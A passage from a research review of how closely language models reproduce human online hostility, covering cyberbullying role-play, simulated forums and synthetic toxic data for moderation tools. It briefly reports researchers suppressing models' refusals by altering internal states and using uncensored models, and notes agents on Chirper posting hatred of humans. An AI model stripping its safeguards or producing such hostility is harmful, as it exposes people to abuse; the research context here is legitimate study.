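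Other researchers have had more success with fine-tuning. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had Qwen3 8B answer political tweets in English and German after seeing three of the user's previous replies. Without fine-tuning, the model's replies expressed more positive emotion than the real ones. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples per language brought the replies closer to human ones on every group of features, though a classifier could still often tell them apart. *When Detection Fails* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning reduced the differences from human tweets on almost all linguistic features. These results probably conflict less with those of Pagan and colleagues than they appear to, because Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, to prompts that already contained examples and relevant posts, so it had less left to correct.

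#### Sounding human and meaning the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also checked whether the models said what the real users had said, using the cosine between the vectors of the generated and human replies (higher means closer in meaning). Then they chose one of the 20 candidates in two different ways, either for its similarity to the human reply or for its chance of passing as human. The median similarities were:

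| Platform | Standard setup | Chosen for similar meaning | Chosen to pass as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Pagan and colleagues describe a trade-off between sounding human and matching the human's meaning, but the two qualities look unrelated within a set of 20 candidate replies. The same candidate won on both 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance and almost never if the qualities conflicted. The loss of meaning seems to come mainly from the prompts that made the replies sound more human, because these lowered the similarity in meaning before any selection took place.

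A hostile reply can be appropriately rude but attack the wrong target, as when Gemma attacked Biden in Nudo and colleagues' study. A toxicity score would not reveal this mistake.

### Why readers and classifiers disagree

The readers in Bouleimen and colleagues' study were right 61% of the time, and Pagan and colleagues' classifier was right at least 70% of the time. Both could detect a difference between generated and human text, so the results conflict only over how easy it is to detect. The two percentages are hard to compare directly because the studies used different models, subjects and lengths of text. The classifier also had a large advantage because it was trained on thousands of labelled replies, while the readers had no training.

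Some differences are also nearly impossible to detect in a single text. Suppose that 12% of people's replies are rude but only 4% of a model's. Seeing one polite reply raises the odds that a model wrote it by only 9% (0.96 / 0.88 = 1.09), because 96% of the model's replies and 88% of the people's are polite. In a hundred replies, though, the people would write about 12 rude ones and the model about four. Gaps like this matter to a researcher simulating a whole forum, even if no reader would notice them.

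The newest models are much better at recognising generated text than the people in these studies. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones, which matched a leading commercial detector. Claude Opus 5.5 could usually name the company behind a text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so recent models evidently still have recognisable styles. But the texts in the main collection, which included essays, reviews, news and fiction, averaged 751 words, and a one-line insult gives a detector far less evidence.

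### Hostility by role in cyberbullying

Bullying usually involves several people, some more hostile than others. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, tested whether models reproduce those differences. Their "authentic" data were ten WhatsApp chats, with 2,192 messages, in which teenagers acted out scenarios as a bully, a victim or a supporter of either. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to watch him dance ballet. GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 40 conversations from the same scenarios. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the prompt until they had enough conversations.

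A Detoxify classifier gave the teenagers' messages these average scores:

| Role | Mean toxicity | Share of the four scores added together |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.268 | 36% |
| Bully's supporter | 0.243 | 33% |
| Victim's supporter | 0.178 | 24% |
| Victim | 0.055 | 7% |

The shares in the last column show how toxicity is distributed across roles, regardless of its overall level. A model that doubled all four scores would be far too toxic, but its shares would not change.

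Llama came closest to the authentic toxicity levels, with its scores differing by 0.060 on average. GPT-4o's average gap was 0.155. It scored too low in every role, averaging only about 0.03 across the roles, compared with 0.19 for the teenagers. Grok's gap was 0.179, mostly or entirely because it was too toxic. Grok matched the pattern across roles best, but only slightly. It scored 0.012 on a measure of the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical, and the others scored no more than about 0.016.

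Profanity shows a similar difference between models. Grok's bullies swore more than four times as often as real bullies. Llama's bullies swore about as much as real ones, but their supporters swore less than half as much as real supporters.

The models were least realistic when writing the victim's supporters. In the teenagers' chats, these supporters gave orders and made accusations more often than anyone else, and about 5% of their messages were jokes. Only a quarter of their messages defended someone or apologised. In the generated chats, that share was 71% for GPT-4o, 81% for Llama and 99% for Grok, and the jokes almost disappeared. The models seem to have portrayed supporters as purely defensive, although real ones can be quite aggressive.

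The generated bullies also addressed people less directly. Words such as "you" made up 7.5% of the authentic bullies' words, compared with 6.0% of Llama's, 4.9% of Grok's and 3.6% of GPT-4o's. A model judge with the bias Yue found would therefore be more likely to overrate the teenagers' messages than the generated ones.

None of the models fully reproduced how toxicity rose and fell in the authentic chats, where it was high near the start, peaked again around the middle and declined towards the end. The correlation with this curve was 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for Llama, but −0.33 for Grok, whose toxicity tended to move in the opposite direction. The curve is uncertain because it comes from only ten authentic chats, and a second set of real chats might not match it much better.

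Three annotators also rated extracts without knowing which were authentic. They found cyberbullying in all the extracts from the teenagers, Grok and Llama, but in only two-thirds of GPT-4o's. They scored how plausible each exchange was among teenagers from 1 to 5, and the authentic chats averaged 4.38, Llama 4.36, GPT-4o 4.11 and Grok 4.04. GPT-4o's score is surprisingly high, given that its conversations had about a sixth of the toxicity of the authentic chats. This suggests that realism ratings are a poor check on how hostile the text is.

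The teenagers were also role-playing, so they may have held back because researchers would read the chats, or exaggerated because they had been told to be bullies. The comparison therefore shows how close the models came to teenagers' role-play, which may differ from real bullying between classmates.

### Political arguments after the launch of ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues approached the question from another direction, by looking for changes in real political arguments after ChatGPT became available. They did not test text that they knew a model had written. They compared comments on r/politics from the three months before and the three months after the launch on November 30, 2022. To allow for seasonal changes, they subtracted the change over the same dates a year earlier:

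effect = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22)

All the commenters had already been active in 2021, so a wave of new users can't explain the result.

After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, but both became less hostile and less toxic. Wang and colleagues call this ideological polarisation with affective moderation. Comments that probably involved a model tended to shift towards the view in the post they answered. Most political discussion takes place among people who already agree, so this shift would reinforce their views without much quarrelling.

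The average hostility score fell by only about 0.004 and average toxicity by about 0.002, roughly 1% in each case. Wang and colleagues note that the change in toxicity would move a comment from the middle of its group to the least toxic fifth. Such a small change can move a comment that far only because so many comments have almost the same score.

It is also uncertain whether models caused the fall. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they ran every comment through an automatic detector and classed the 30% that seemed least human as model-assisted. But three of the four periods they compared came before ChatGPT launched, yet the detector gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being human, so it must have mistaken many human comments for generated ones.

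Toxicity fell among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of model use. It did not change by a statistically significant amount among occasional commenters, whose writing showed more. Comments classed as human also became less hostile. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite generated comments improved the tone of the whole forum and that people adapted to it. The US midterm elections on November 8, 2022 are a simpler explanation. The "before" period included a heated campaign and most of the "after" period did not, and there was no such election in 2021. The study is therefore weak evidence about how hostile generated comments are.

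### Emotional tone and reactions to other people

Some models can reproduce the average toxicity of a group of people, as Llama roughly did for the cyberbullying chats, and most get the order of bullies and victims right. Models have more difficulty reproducing the emotional tone of individual messages and the way people react to each other.

The statistics in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) appear to fit the usual pattern of generated text being too pleasant, although the paper concludes the opposite. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, by then a very old model, imitate commenters on Reddit's r/science forum, and concluded that it overstated anger and understated joy. But they subtracted the generated comments' scores from the real ones', and the average difference was positive for anger and negative for joy,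 which means that the real comments were angrier and less joyful. They interpreted a negative difference correctly for formality, concluding that Gemini was too formal. Their conclusions about anger and joy therefore appear to be backwards, unless the paper misstates the order of subtraction.

Much of the newer evidence comes from simulated customers, which developers use to test customer-service systems. A traveller who can't get an airline to change a booking has a good reason to be angry, so these simulations are a reasonable test of everyday hostility, though not of abuse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. For each feature of behaviour, they calculated

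similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here M is the model's value and H is the human value, so equal values give 100. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), for example, simulated customers used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, which would give a similarity of 67. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite partly corrected the difference.

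In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 scored 47 for communication style, which includes politeness, while different groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other. It did much better on reactions to the system's errors, scoring 88 against 94 for people, but other models scored as low as 51. The simulated customers were generally too cooperative, and they quietly tried another approach when something went wrong, whereas people complained. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) likewise reports that real users were direct, emotional and often confrontational when a service failed, while simulated ones hedged and stayed polite.

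A prompt that asks for more anger might raise the average without making it appear at the right moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tested this timing by taking real conversations with chatbots and having models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back more when the chatbot challenged an opinion they had stated. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. Showing the main simulator real examples did not help, but a prompt that limited what it was supposed to know did. The main simulator had been responding mostly to the chatbot's factual errors, while people also objected to being contradicted.

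These tests concern irritation with a machine, which is very different from contempt for another person. No published study appears to have compared hostile comments written by people with those written by the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Pagan and colleagues have published their code, so repeating their test on newer models would be fairly easy, but refusals would probably remove many of the most hostile cases from the comparison.

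## Hostility in simulated online communities

In a social simulation, many agents driven by language models post and reply on an artificial platform, where they read each other's messages. An error in tone can therefore spread or fade as the discussion goes on, and a test of single replies would miss this change.

Researchers take on this extra difficulty because real platforms are hard to study. Companies have restricted access to their data, and toxic posts are rare enough that collecting a useful number takes a very large sample. Testing moderation on real users also raises an ethical problem, because some of them have to be left exposed to abuse. And if a real forum bans its worst users in March and is calmer by May, nobody can find out what May would have been like without the bans. In a simulation, a researcher can go back to March and run the same months again without them.

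Social scientists have simulated groups since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how neighbourhoods become segregated. His agents, and most later ones, followed simple rules. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) recounts how interest faded after 2010, partly because critics thought the rules arbitrary, and revived in 2023 when researchers began to use language models as agents. Language models are useful for research on hostility because they can write insults that other agents can answer, whereas a rule can only make an agent "attack" at a set rate, such as one time in ten.

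### The Voat simulation

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, is the most thorough comparison of a simulated forum's toxicity with that of a real one. The researchers simulated v/technology, a forum on Voat, a defunct site that resembled Reddit. Its users leaned to the right, so the researchers made every agent right-of-centre.

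Each run begins with 50 agents. At the end of every simulated day, the software removes some of the least active agents and adds new ones to imitate Voat's high turnover. On its turn, an agent first answers anyone who has mentioned it. The model can then do nothing or take one of two actions, which the software draws at random from posting, sharing a link, commenting, reading and searching.

When the model chooses to comment, the software selects a post from the feed, which ranks recent posts by their total likes and dislikes. It shows the model up to three earlier messages from the thread and asks for a reply in character. The software then posts the reply to the server, where other agents may see it. The agents have no memory of their own, so an agent that traded insults with someone yesterday has no record of the exchange today unless those messages are displayed. After 30 simulated days,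 a classifier scores every text.

The researchers used an uncensored model, Dolphin Mistral 24B, to avoid the usual politeness of language models. They ran the simulation 30 times with different random seeds and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. Most earlier simulations had been run only once, which makes it impossible to tell a consistent pattern from a chance result.

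The toxicity trait in each agent's description was "absolutely no" with 80% probability, "no" with 15% and "moderately" with 5%. Measured toxicity rose in that order in all 30 runs, so the trait can be used to control toxicity. Activity was also close to Voat's, with 593 threads per run compared with 569, and 610 users compared with 591. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had set the population and posting rates using other periods from the same forum.

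The toxicity scores were further off, and in a revealing way. A root post is one that opens a thread:

| Mean toxicity | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Root posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| All texts | 0.143 | 0.119 |

Simulated root posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were about 15% less toxic. These errors partly cancel in the overall mean, which is about a fifth too high. Root posts made up about 40% of the simulated texts. If they had averaged 0.055, the overall mean would have equalled Voat's, even though root posts would still have been almost twice as toxic as real ones and comments would still have been too mild. A researcher who adjusted the agents only until the overall mean looked right could therefore leave the toxicity of both posts and comments wrong.

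The researchers attribute the confrontational tone of the root posts to the combined effect of the personas, the prompts for opening a thread and the links they supplied. The format may also matter. A real submission to a link-sharing forum is often little more than a headline, but a simulated user who shares an article also writes a commentary on it, which leaves more room for hostility.

The simulated comments were probably mild partly because the agents lacked memory. Toxicity did not rise with depth in a thread once the researchers controlled for the difference between posts and comments. In the simulation, 5.9% of the links between users involved more than one exchange, compared with 8.7% on Voat. The most active 1% of users wrote about 30% of Voat's root posts but only 5% of the simulated ones. Long feuds and notorious regulars are plausible sources of hostility on a real forum, and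 the simulation had few of either.

The researchers measured toxicity with a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset that focuses on minority groups. If simulated users mentioned these groups more often when opening a thread, the classifier could exaggerate the excess toxicity in their opening posts.

To find the source of the toxicity, the researchers changed one setting at a time in separate 10-day runs. Neutral personas reduced mean toxicity by 46.7% and roughly halved the share of texts scoring above 0.5, while activity and topics stayed much the same. Removing only the personas' political leanings had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Changing the randomness of the model's word choice had very little effect. Of the settings tested, persona wording affected toxicity most, but the size of the effect may not carry over to the main simulation. Mean toxicity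 in the baseline 10-day runs was 0.459, more than three times the level in the 30-day runs, and neutral personas reduced it to about 0.245, still twice the level on Voat.

### Running the same argument twice

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) presents COSMOS, a simulator that runs two versions of a discussion in parallel, one without moderation and one with it. The same agents act in the same order in both, and the model uses the same random seed for each pair of texts, so identical inputs give identical outputs. The versions can therefore diverge only after a moderator intervenes. If a warning makes one agent's next comment politer, whoever replies to that comment sees a different text and may become politer as well.

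The simulation has 30 agents, with demographic details based on a US survey and personality scores based on those of real Reddit users. The model is an uncensored version of SOLAR, which has about 10 billion parameters.

Fidone and colleagues wanted a prompt that would neither promote nor inhibit toxicity, so they compared three. When the prompt didn't mention toxicity, almost no texts scored above 0.6 on Perspective, although the model was uncensored. When the prompt explicitly allowed toxic language, 27% scored above 0.6. In the third prompt, they told the model to decide whether to be toxic based on the user's personality and the topic or thread, and 8% of texts scored above 0.6. They chose this prompt because its scores were distributed most like those of real Reddit comments. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.07, where 0 means identical, compared with 1.37 and 0.57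 for the other prompts.

This is a sensible way to choose a prompt, but it means that the Reddit comments can't also serve as independent evidence that the overall level is realistic. The links between personality and toxicity are a somewhat better test:

| Correlation with toxicity | Reddit users | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.04 | 0.07 |

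All three correlations have the right sign but are too strong. The agents may be caricatures, like the imitated Twitter users in the study by Nudo and colleagues. Alternatively, the correlations may be weaker in real people because their personality scores contain errors, while an agent's personality is exactly what its profile states. In either case, the prompt told the model to take personality into account, so some link was almost guaranteed.

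#### Contagion

Toxic comments tended to attract toxic replies, with a correlation of 0.39. In another run, Fidone and colleagues put the five most toxic agents together with the least toxic one. The agents, including the least toxic, became markedly more toxic than they had been in the full group. They interpret both results as contagion.

The correlation is weak evidence for that. Half the topics were ones such as abortion and immigration and half were ones such as food and travel, so a comment and its reply could both be toxic because of their shared topic. The second result is stronger evidence, but the prompt told agents to consider the thread when deciding whether to be toxic, and a similar instruction had strengthened the trolls' influence in SynDisco.

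*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cleaner design. The researchers start two discussions from the same real post with the same random seed, and make the first agent toxic in one and neutral in the other. Any later difference between the discussions must come from that agent. To account for variation between discussions, they use 200 starting points in each of seven arrangements of who replies to whom.

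#### Warnings and bans

COSMOS treats a score above 0.6 as a violation. The researchers tried a standard warning, warnings that a model tailored to the offender, and bans. They measured the effect as

change = (total toxicity with moderation − total without) / total without

The standard warning reduced total toxicity by only about 2% on average over five runs, and toxicity rose in two of them. The best tailored warnings, which let the moderator model choose its tone, reduced it by about 8%. Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation is more effective, but the reduction was significant at the 5% level in only one of the five runs, and tailored warnings with a fixed empathetic or authoritative tone did worse.

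Banning agents after their second violation cut total toxicity by roughly half, largely because it removed 45% of all posts and comments. Deleting the same share at random would have cut the total by about 45%. The average toxicity of the remaining text fell by only about an eighth, and the researchers note that the ban was little better than chance at separating toxic texts from harmless ones.

### A platform populated by agents

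Chirper.ai is a live site similar to X, and its agents are not part of an experiment. Members of the public create the accounts and can describe each one's character, but the agents write all the posts and decide whom to follow. They have memories of their past actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

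They counted an agent as toxic if at least one of its posts scored above 0.5 on Perspective, which was true of 31%. Then they tested whether toxic agents followed one another, using the assortativity coefficient:

assortativity = (share of links within a group − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

A coefficient of 0 means that agents follow others regardless of toxicity, and 1 means that toxic and non-toxic agents never follow each other. The coefficient was 0.064 on Chirper, and an earlier study found 0.125 among Twitter users discussing the 2018 US midterm elections. Both are small. If 31% of users are toxic and everyone has the same number of links, about 57% of links would connect two toxic users or two non-toxic users by chance. A coefficient of 0.064 raises that to 60%, and 0.125 raises it to 63%.

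One toxic post in a year is a loose criterion. The agents wrote more than 200 posts each on average, and an agent with a 0.2% chance of being toxic in any one post would have about a one in three chance of writing at least one toxic post in 200. The criterion could therefore make the two groups more alike and hide some of the clustering. But when Hashemi and Macy compared agents with at least four toxic posts to agents with none, the coefficient was 0.100, still half the human figure of 0.200.

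The length of the study may also explain why toxicity looked more concentrated in earlier data. In *Are you in a Masquerade?*, Li, Yang and Zhao (2023) examined the platform's first three months, when it ran on ChatGPT. They found that over 97% of the content was non-toxic and that a few accounts produced much of the rest. In the longer record, most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents, a pattern also seen among people.

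Toxic agents cluster less than toxic people, although they were nearly twice as likely to follow an agent that posted about similar things. Nobody has established why. One possible reason is that people leave or block those who insult them and seek out others with the same grudges, while an agent has less reason to do either. Communities with similar toxicity scores can also differ greatly in the kind of hostility they contain. A major theme of the agents' toxic posts was hatred of humans, which had its own hashtag and has no obvious counterpart in arguments between people.

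### The dispute over validity

A simulation has *operational validity* if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, across the situations where researchers intend to use it. Larooij and Törnberg take this standard from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. A simulation can meet the standard without being realistic in every respect, and it can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, the Voat simulation models the number of threads in a small forum reasonably well, but it poorly models where the hostility appears.

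Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations that used language models and concluded that even the most rigorous had not demonstrated operational validity. Many relied mainly on people or other models to judge whether the agents were believable, and many others relied on a loose resemblance to a familiar social pattern. The reviewers argue that language models may make the old problems of simulation worse. Researchers can't trace why a language model wrote a particular reply, whereas they can read the rules of a traditional simulation. Models also tend to portray people as stereotypes, and they may reproduce events from their training data instead of generating them.

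Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) still treats validation as a central bottleneck, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a survey in which most studies that measured variation found less of it among agents than among people. This matters particularly for simulating hostility, because a few extreme users can set the tone of a forum.

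One reply to these criticisms is that a simulation can estimate the effect of a change correctly even if it gets the level of hostility wrong. The paired runs in COSMOS depend on this, as does a proposal in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* to alter the feed or the moderation rules and measure what changes. Suppose a warning lowers toxicity on a real forum from 0.20 to 0.16, and simulated users always score 0.05 lower than real ones. Toxicity in the simulation would fall from 0.15 to 0.11. Both levels are too low by the same amount, so the reduction of 0.04 is still correct.

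The error won't cancel if it depends on what the researcher changes. For example, a simulated user may accept a warning that a real one would resent. Toxicity on the real forum could then rise from 0.20 to 0.22 while the simulation still showed a fall.

By a rough calculation from the published averages, root posts accounted for 32% of the total toxicity in the Voat simulation but only 11% on the real forum. If moderators made every root post harmless, the immediate percentage reduction in toxicity would therefore be about three times as large in the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg similarly report that simulated Reddit users copied the first like or dislike on a comment, as people do, but more strongly. Simulations may therefore be more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

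If an effect comes from the wording of a prompt, even its direction is unreliable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. They described the same personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Someone who used a list for one group of agents and a paragraph for another could easily have mistaken the effect of the format for a social effect.

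Other results were more stable. In the same game, changing how the software presented the history of earlier rounds made little difference. In a simulated social network, doubling the number of posts in each agent's feed from five to ten slightly but reliably increased contact between agents who already agreed. Ye and colleagues did not measure hostility, so the same design choices may not affect it. They recommend testing several versions of the design on several models, with the strictest tests for claims about policy.

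### What remains informative when hostility is built in

Researchers who write hostility into their agents can't present its appearance as a discovery. The Voat researchers acknowledge that the toxicity came from the personas and the uncensored model, not from the platform. The "moderately" toxic agents were the most toxic, which confirms that the instruction worked. The personality correlations in COSMOS are mostly the same kind of result.

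Patterns in a simulation are more interesting when nobody asked for them. The Voat researchers never specified how toxicity should divide between root posts and comments, so the lopsided split is a finding, though one about the simulation. A further experiment could give agents memories of past quarrels. If those agents wrote harsher comments but no harsher root posts, grudges would become a more credible explanation for the hostility of Voat's replies, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

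Comparisons between moderation rules can also be informative, as long as the prompt doesn't include instructions to produce the result. COSMOS only partly meets this condition, because once an agent has received a warning, its prompt includes an instruction to consider past moderation when deciding whether to be toxic. A fairer test would omit this instruction and give some agents an unrelated message of the same length, to check whether the content of the warning matters. If tailored warnings still did better than standard ones across several models and ways of writing the personas, they would be worth trying on people.

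Chirper is different because Hashemi and Macy gave the agents no instructions and nobody assigned the links between them, so the weak clustering is good evidence about how agents behave among themselves. The public wrote hostility into some agents' descriptions, but 4,805 agents had no description. Comparing their toxicity with that of the other agents would give some idea of how much of the toxicity came from the descriptions.

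These simulations cannot establish how real people would respond to a new rule. The best available check would be to simulate a rule change whose effect researchers have already measured on a real forum, preferably a change made after the model's training ended, so that the model could not have read about the outcome. The Voat researchers compared their simulation only with the forum as it was, and Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their agents' reactions to moderation with those of real users.

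## Synthetic toxic data for training and testing moderation tools

Generated hostile text can be useful even when a simulated forum is unrealistic. Moderation software only has to sort or rewrite texts, so its developers need examples of abuse but not predictions of how people would react to it. Real examples are hard to obtain, often for privacy reasons, and someone has to read and label them. Oshima, Hosoda and Iiguni (2026), in *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models*, cite evidence that hate speech harms its victims psychologically and reduces empathy in people who witness it. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) notes that generated data reduce reliance on sensitive real material and have extended detection to languages with few resources.

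Existing datasets also cover some targeted groups far more than others. In HateXplain, a widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, three groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and the ten rarest for only 2.7%. A detector trained on it has few examples of hatred towards the rarer groups to learn from, and developers can generate the missing examples.

### From request to labelled example

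The usual process is to specify the category and level of abuse, generate texts, filter out failures, check the labels, and then train or test a tool. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this process on a large scale in *PersonaHate*. They specified 34 identity groups, a positive or negative attitude, and 2,285 personas, more than half of which a model had inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. Eight language models wrote a short statement for each combination. Software then removed refusals and stray formatting, leaving 791,283 texts. Six judges, a mix of language models and moderation tools, labelled every text, and a text counted as hate speech if at least four of them labelled it that way.

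The label check matters because a request doesn't reliably predict whether the resulting text is hateful. Half of the requests asked for negative views, but only 13.9% of the texts counted as hate speech. The share ranged from 3.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 18.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Labelling each text by its request, as ToxiGen mostly did, would have trained Zhang and colleagues' detectors to treat a lot of ordinary criticism as hate. On a sample of 400 texts, the judges' labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 87% of the time.

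Controlling intensity also requires measuring it. Oshima and colleagues had a small Qwen model write 21,368 candidate sentences and gave each a "hate level" from 0 to 5, based on how many of five classifiers labeled it hateful. Like a Detoxify score, this level measures agreement more than severity. They converted the sentences to speech and used them to train a system that transcribes speech and masks the hateful words.

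One comparison isolates the effect of training order. The researchers trained two versions of the system on equal numbers of samples at levels 4 and 5. The version trained on level 4 before level 5 masked 59.4% of the hateful words, while the version trained on both levels mixed together masked 46.1%. But when the researchers added level 3, the graded order had almost no advantage (50.9% against 50.1%). They did not train a version on human-written sentences, so the experiment can't show whether generated text is a good substitute.

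### Detoxifiers trained on generated insults

A detoxification model rewrites a rude text politely while keeping its meaning. It learns from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, which people usually have to write. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested whether language models could write the toxic half. They altered the internal states of five open-weight models to suppress refusals and had them rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The sentences came from ParaDetox, a collection of human-made pairs, and from negative film reviews. The researchers then trained BART, an older model that is good at rewriting, on each generated set and tested it on toxic sentences written by people.

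They scored each rewrite on three qualities from 0 to 1 and multiplied them:

joint score = average of (non-toxicity × similarity in meaning × fluency)

The table shows the joint scores, with the number of distinct insults in the training data in brackets:

| Author of the toxic half | ParaDetox sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.481 (390) | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.434 (342) | 0.322 (353) |
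| Llama 3 70B | 0.451 (293) | 0.362 (326) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.428 (320) | 0.349 (363) |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.455 (367) | 0.338 (386) |
| Cogito v1 8B | 0.459 (310) | 0.334 (371) |

Every generated set gave worse results than the human one, by 5 to 11% with ParaDetox sentences and 25 to 33% with film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated insults. Qwen3 32B, for example, used one expletive more than 15,000 times, about two and a half times as often as the most common term in the human data.

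Repeating a few insults too often can keep a model from learning to replace the rest. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pairs and 100 different insults, and a model needs about 50 examples to learn to replace each one. If the insults are evenly spread, each appears 100 times and the model learns to replace them all. If one appears 9,010 times and the other 99 appear ten times each, the model learns to replace only the first and leaves the others in place, although the number of different insults is still 100. The results show a mild version of this. The detoxifier trained on human text left 34 different insults in its rewrites of the test sentences, and the other detoxifiers left between 36 and 49.

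Models may also use insults in a way that makes detoxification too easy to learn. A detoxifier can make "They bloody well built it in the wrong place" polite by deleting two words, but "Some muppet built it in the wrong place" needs a new subject. In the examples printed in the paper, the generated sentences tend to be of the first kind, so a detoxifier trained on them might learn to delete words when it should rephrase.

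But the lack of variety can't explain the largest losses. For all five generators, the film-review sets contained more distinct insults than the ParaDetox sets, yet they produced much worse detoxifiers. The three parts of the joint score suggest a different cause. With Llama 3 8B and film reviews, similarity in meaning fell from 0.634 to 0.481 and fluency from 0.865 to 0.764, while non-toxicity hardly changed. The first two scores kept 76% and 88% of their value, and multiplying these gives 67%, which accounts for the entire 33% loss in the joint score. Pletenev and colleagues observe that adding abuse to a review that is already negative often distorts its meaning, and a detoxifier trained on such mismatched pairs learns to change the meaning too.

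The explanation fits the smaller losses better. With ParaDetox sentences, meaning and fluency stayed close to the human baseline, and most of the worst loss came from toxicity that the detoxifier failed to remove. Even there, variety did not predict which generator was best. Llama 3 70B used the fewest distinct insults of the five and still beat Llama 3 8B. The human baseline also had an advantage because its training and test sentences came from the same collection.

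Whether the model writes the toxic or the polite side of a pair seems to matter a great deal. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) started with toxic sentences written by people and had nine open-weight models write the polite versions, producing 16,000 pairs in German, French, Spanish and Russian. In the three languages where a comparison was possible, detoxifiers trained on 400 of these pairs did better on average than those trained on 400 human-made pairs. This probably overstates the benefit of the synthetic data, because the researchers had kept the rewrites that scored highest on non-toxicity and similarity, two of the three qualities in the final test. Still, it makes sense that generated politeness would do less harm than generated abuse, because a detoxifier has to recognise every insult people use but needs only one good way to be polite.

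### Adding generated text to real text

Developers can usually combine real and generated data. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) replaced half of the real training data from four hate speech collections with generated toxic text. Their generator is a set of small networks, one for each category of abuse, trained against a classifier that tries to tell real texts from generated ones. Training alternates between moving the generator's output away from a pool of neutral sentences, which makes it more toxic, and making it harder to distinguish from real posts. A language model supplies only the neutral sentences, so the method works even with a model that won't write abuse.

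The researchers trained two common classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and measured F1 for the hateful categories. These are averages over the four collections, out of 100:

| Added to the real half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of the real toxic texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Real toxic texts translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Text from Mistral 7B, prompted with real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
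| Text from GPT-4.1 nano, prompted | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Text from ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The missing real texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN recovered most of the performance the classifiers had lost because of the missing data, but it was only slightly better than much simpler methods. It beat translation into German and back by a little over one point, and Mistral's text by half a point with RoBERTa. With BERT it even beat the missing real texts, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

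Adding text from GPT-4.1 nano to the classifier's training data gave worse results than adding none. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training left the model's text fluent but toned down the hate, so the classifier learned from nearly harmless sentences labelled as hate. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) similarly reports that generated abuse often reflects the safety limits of the model that produced it.

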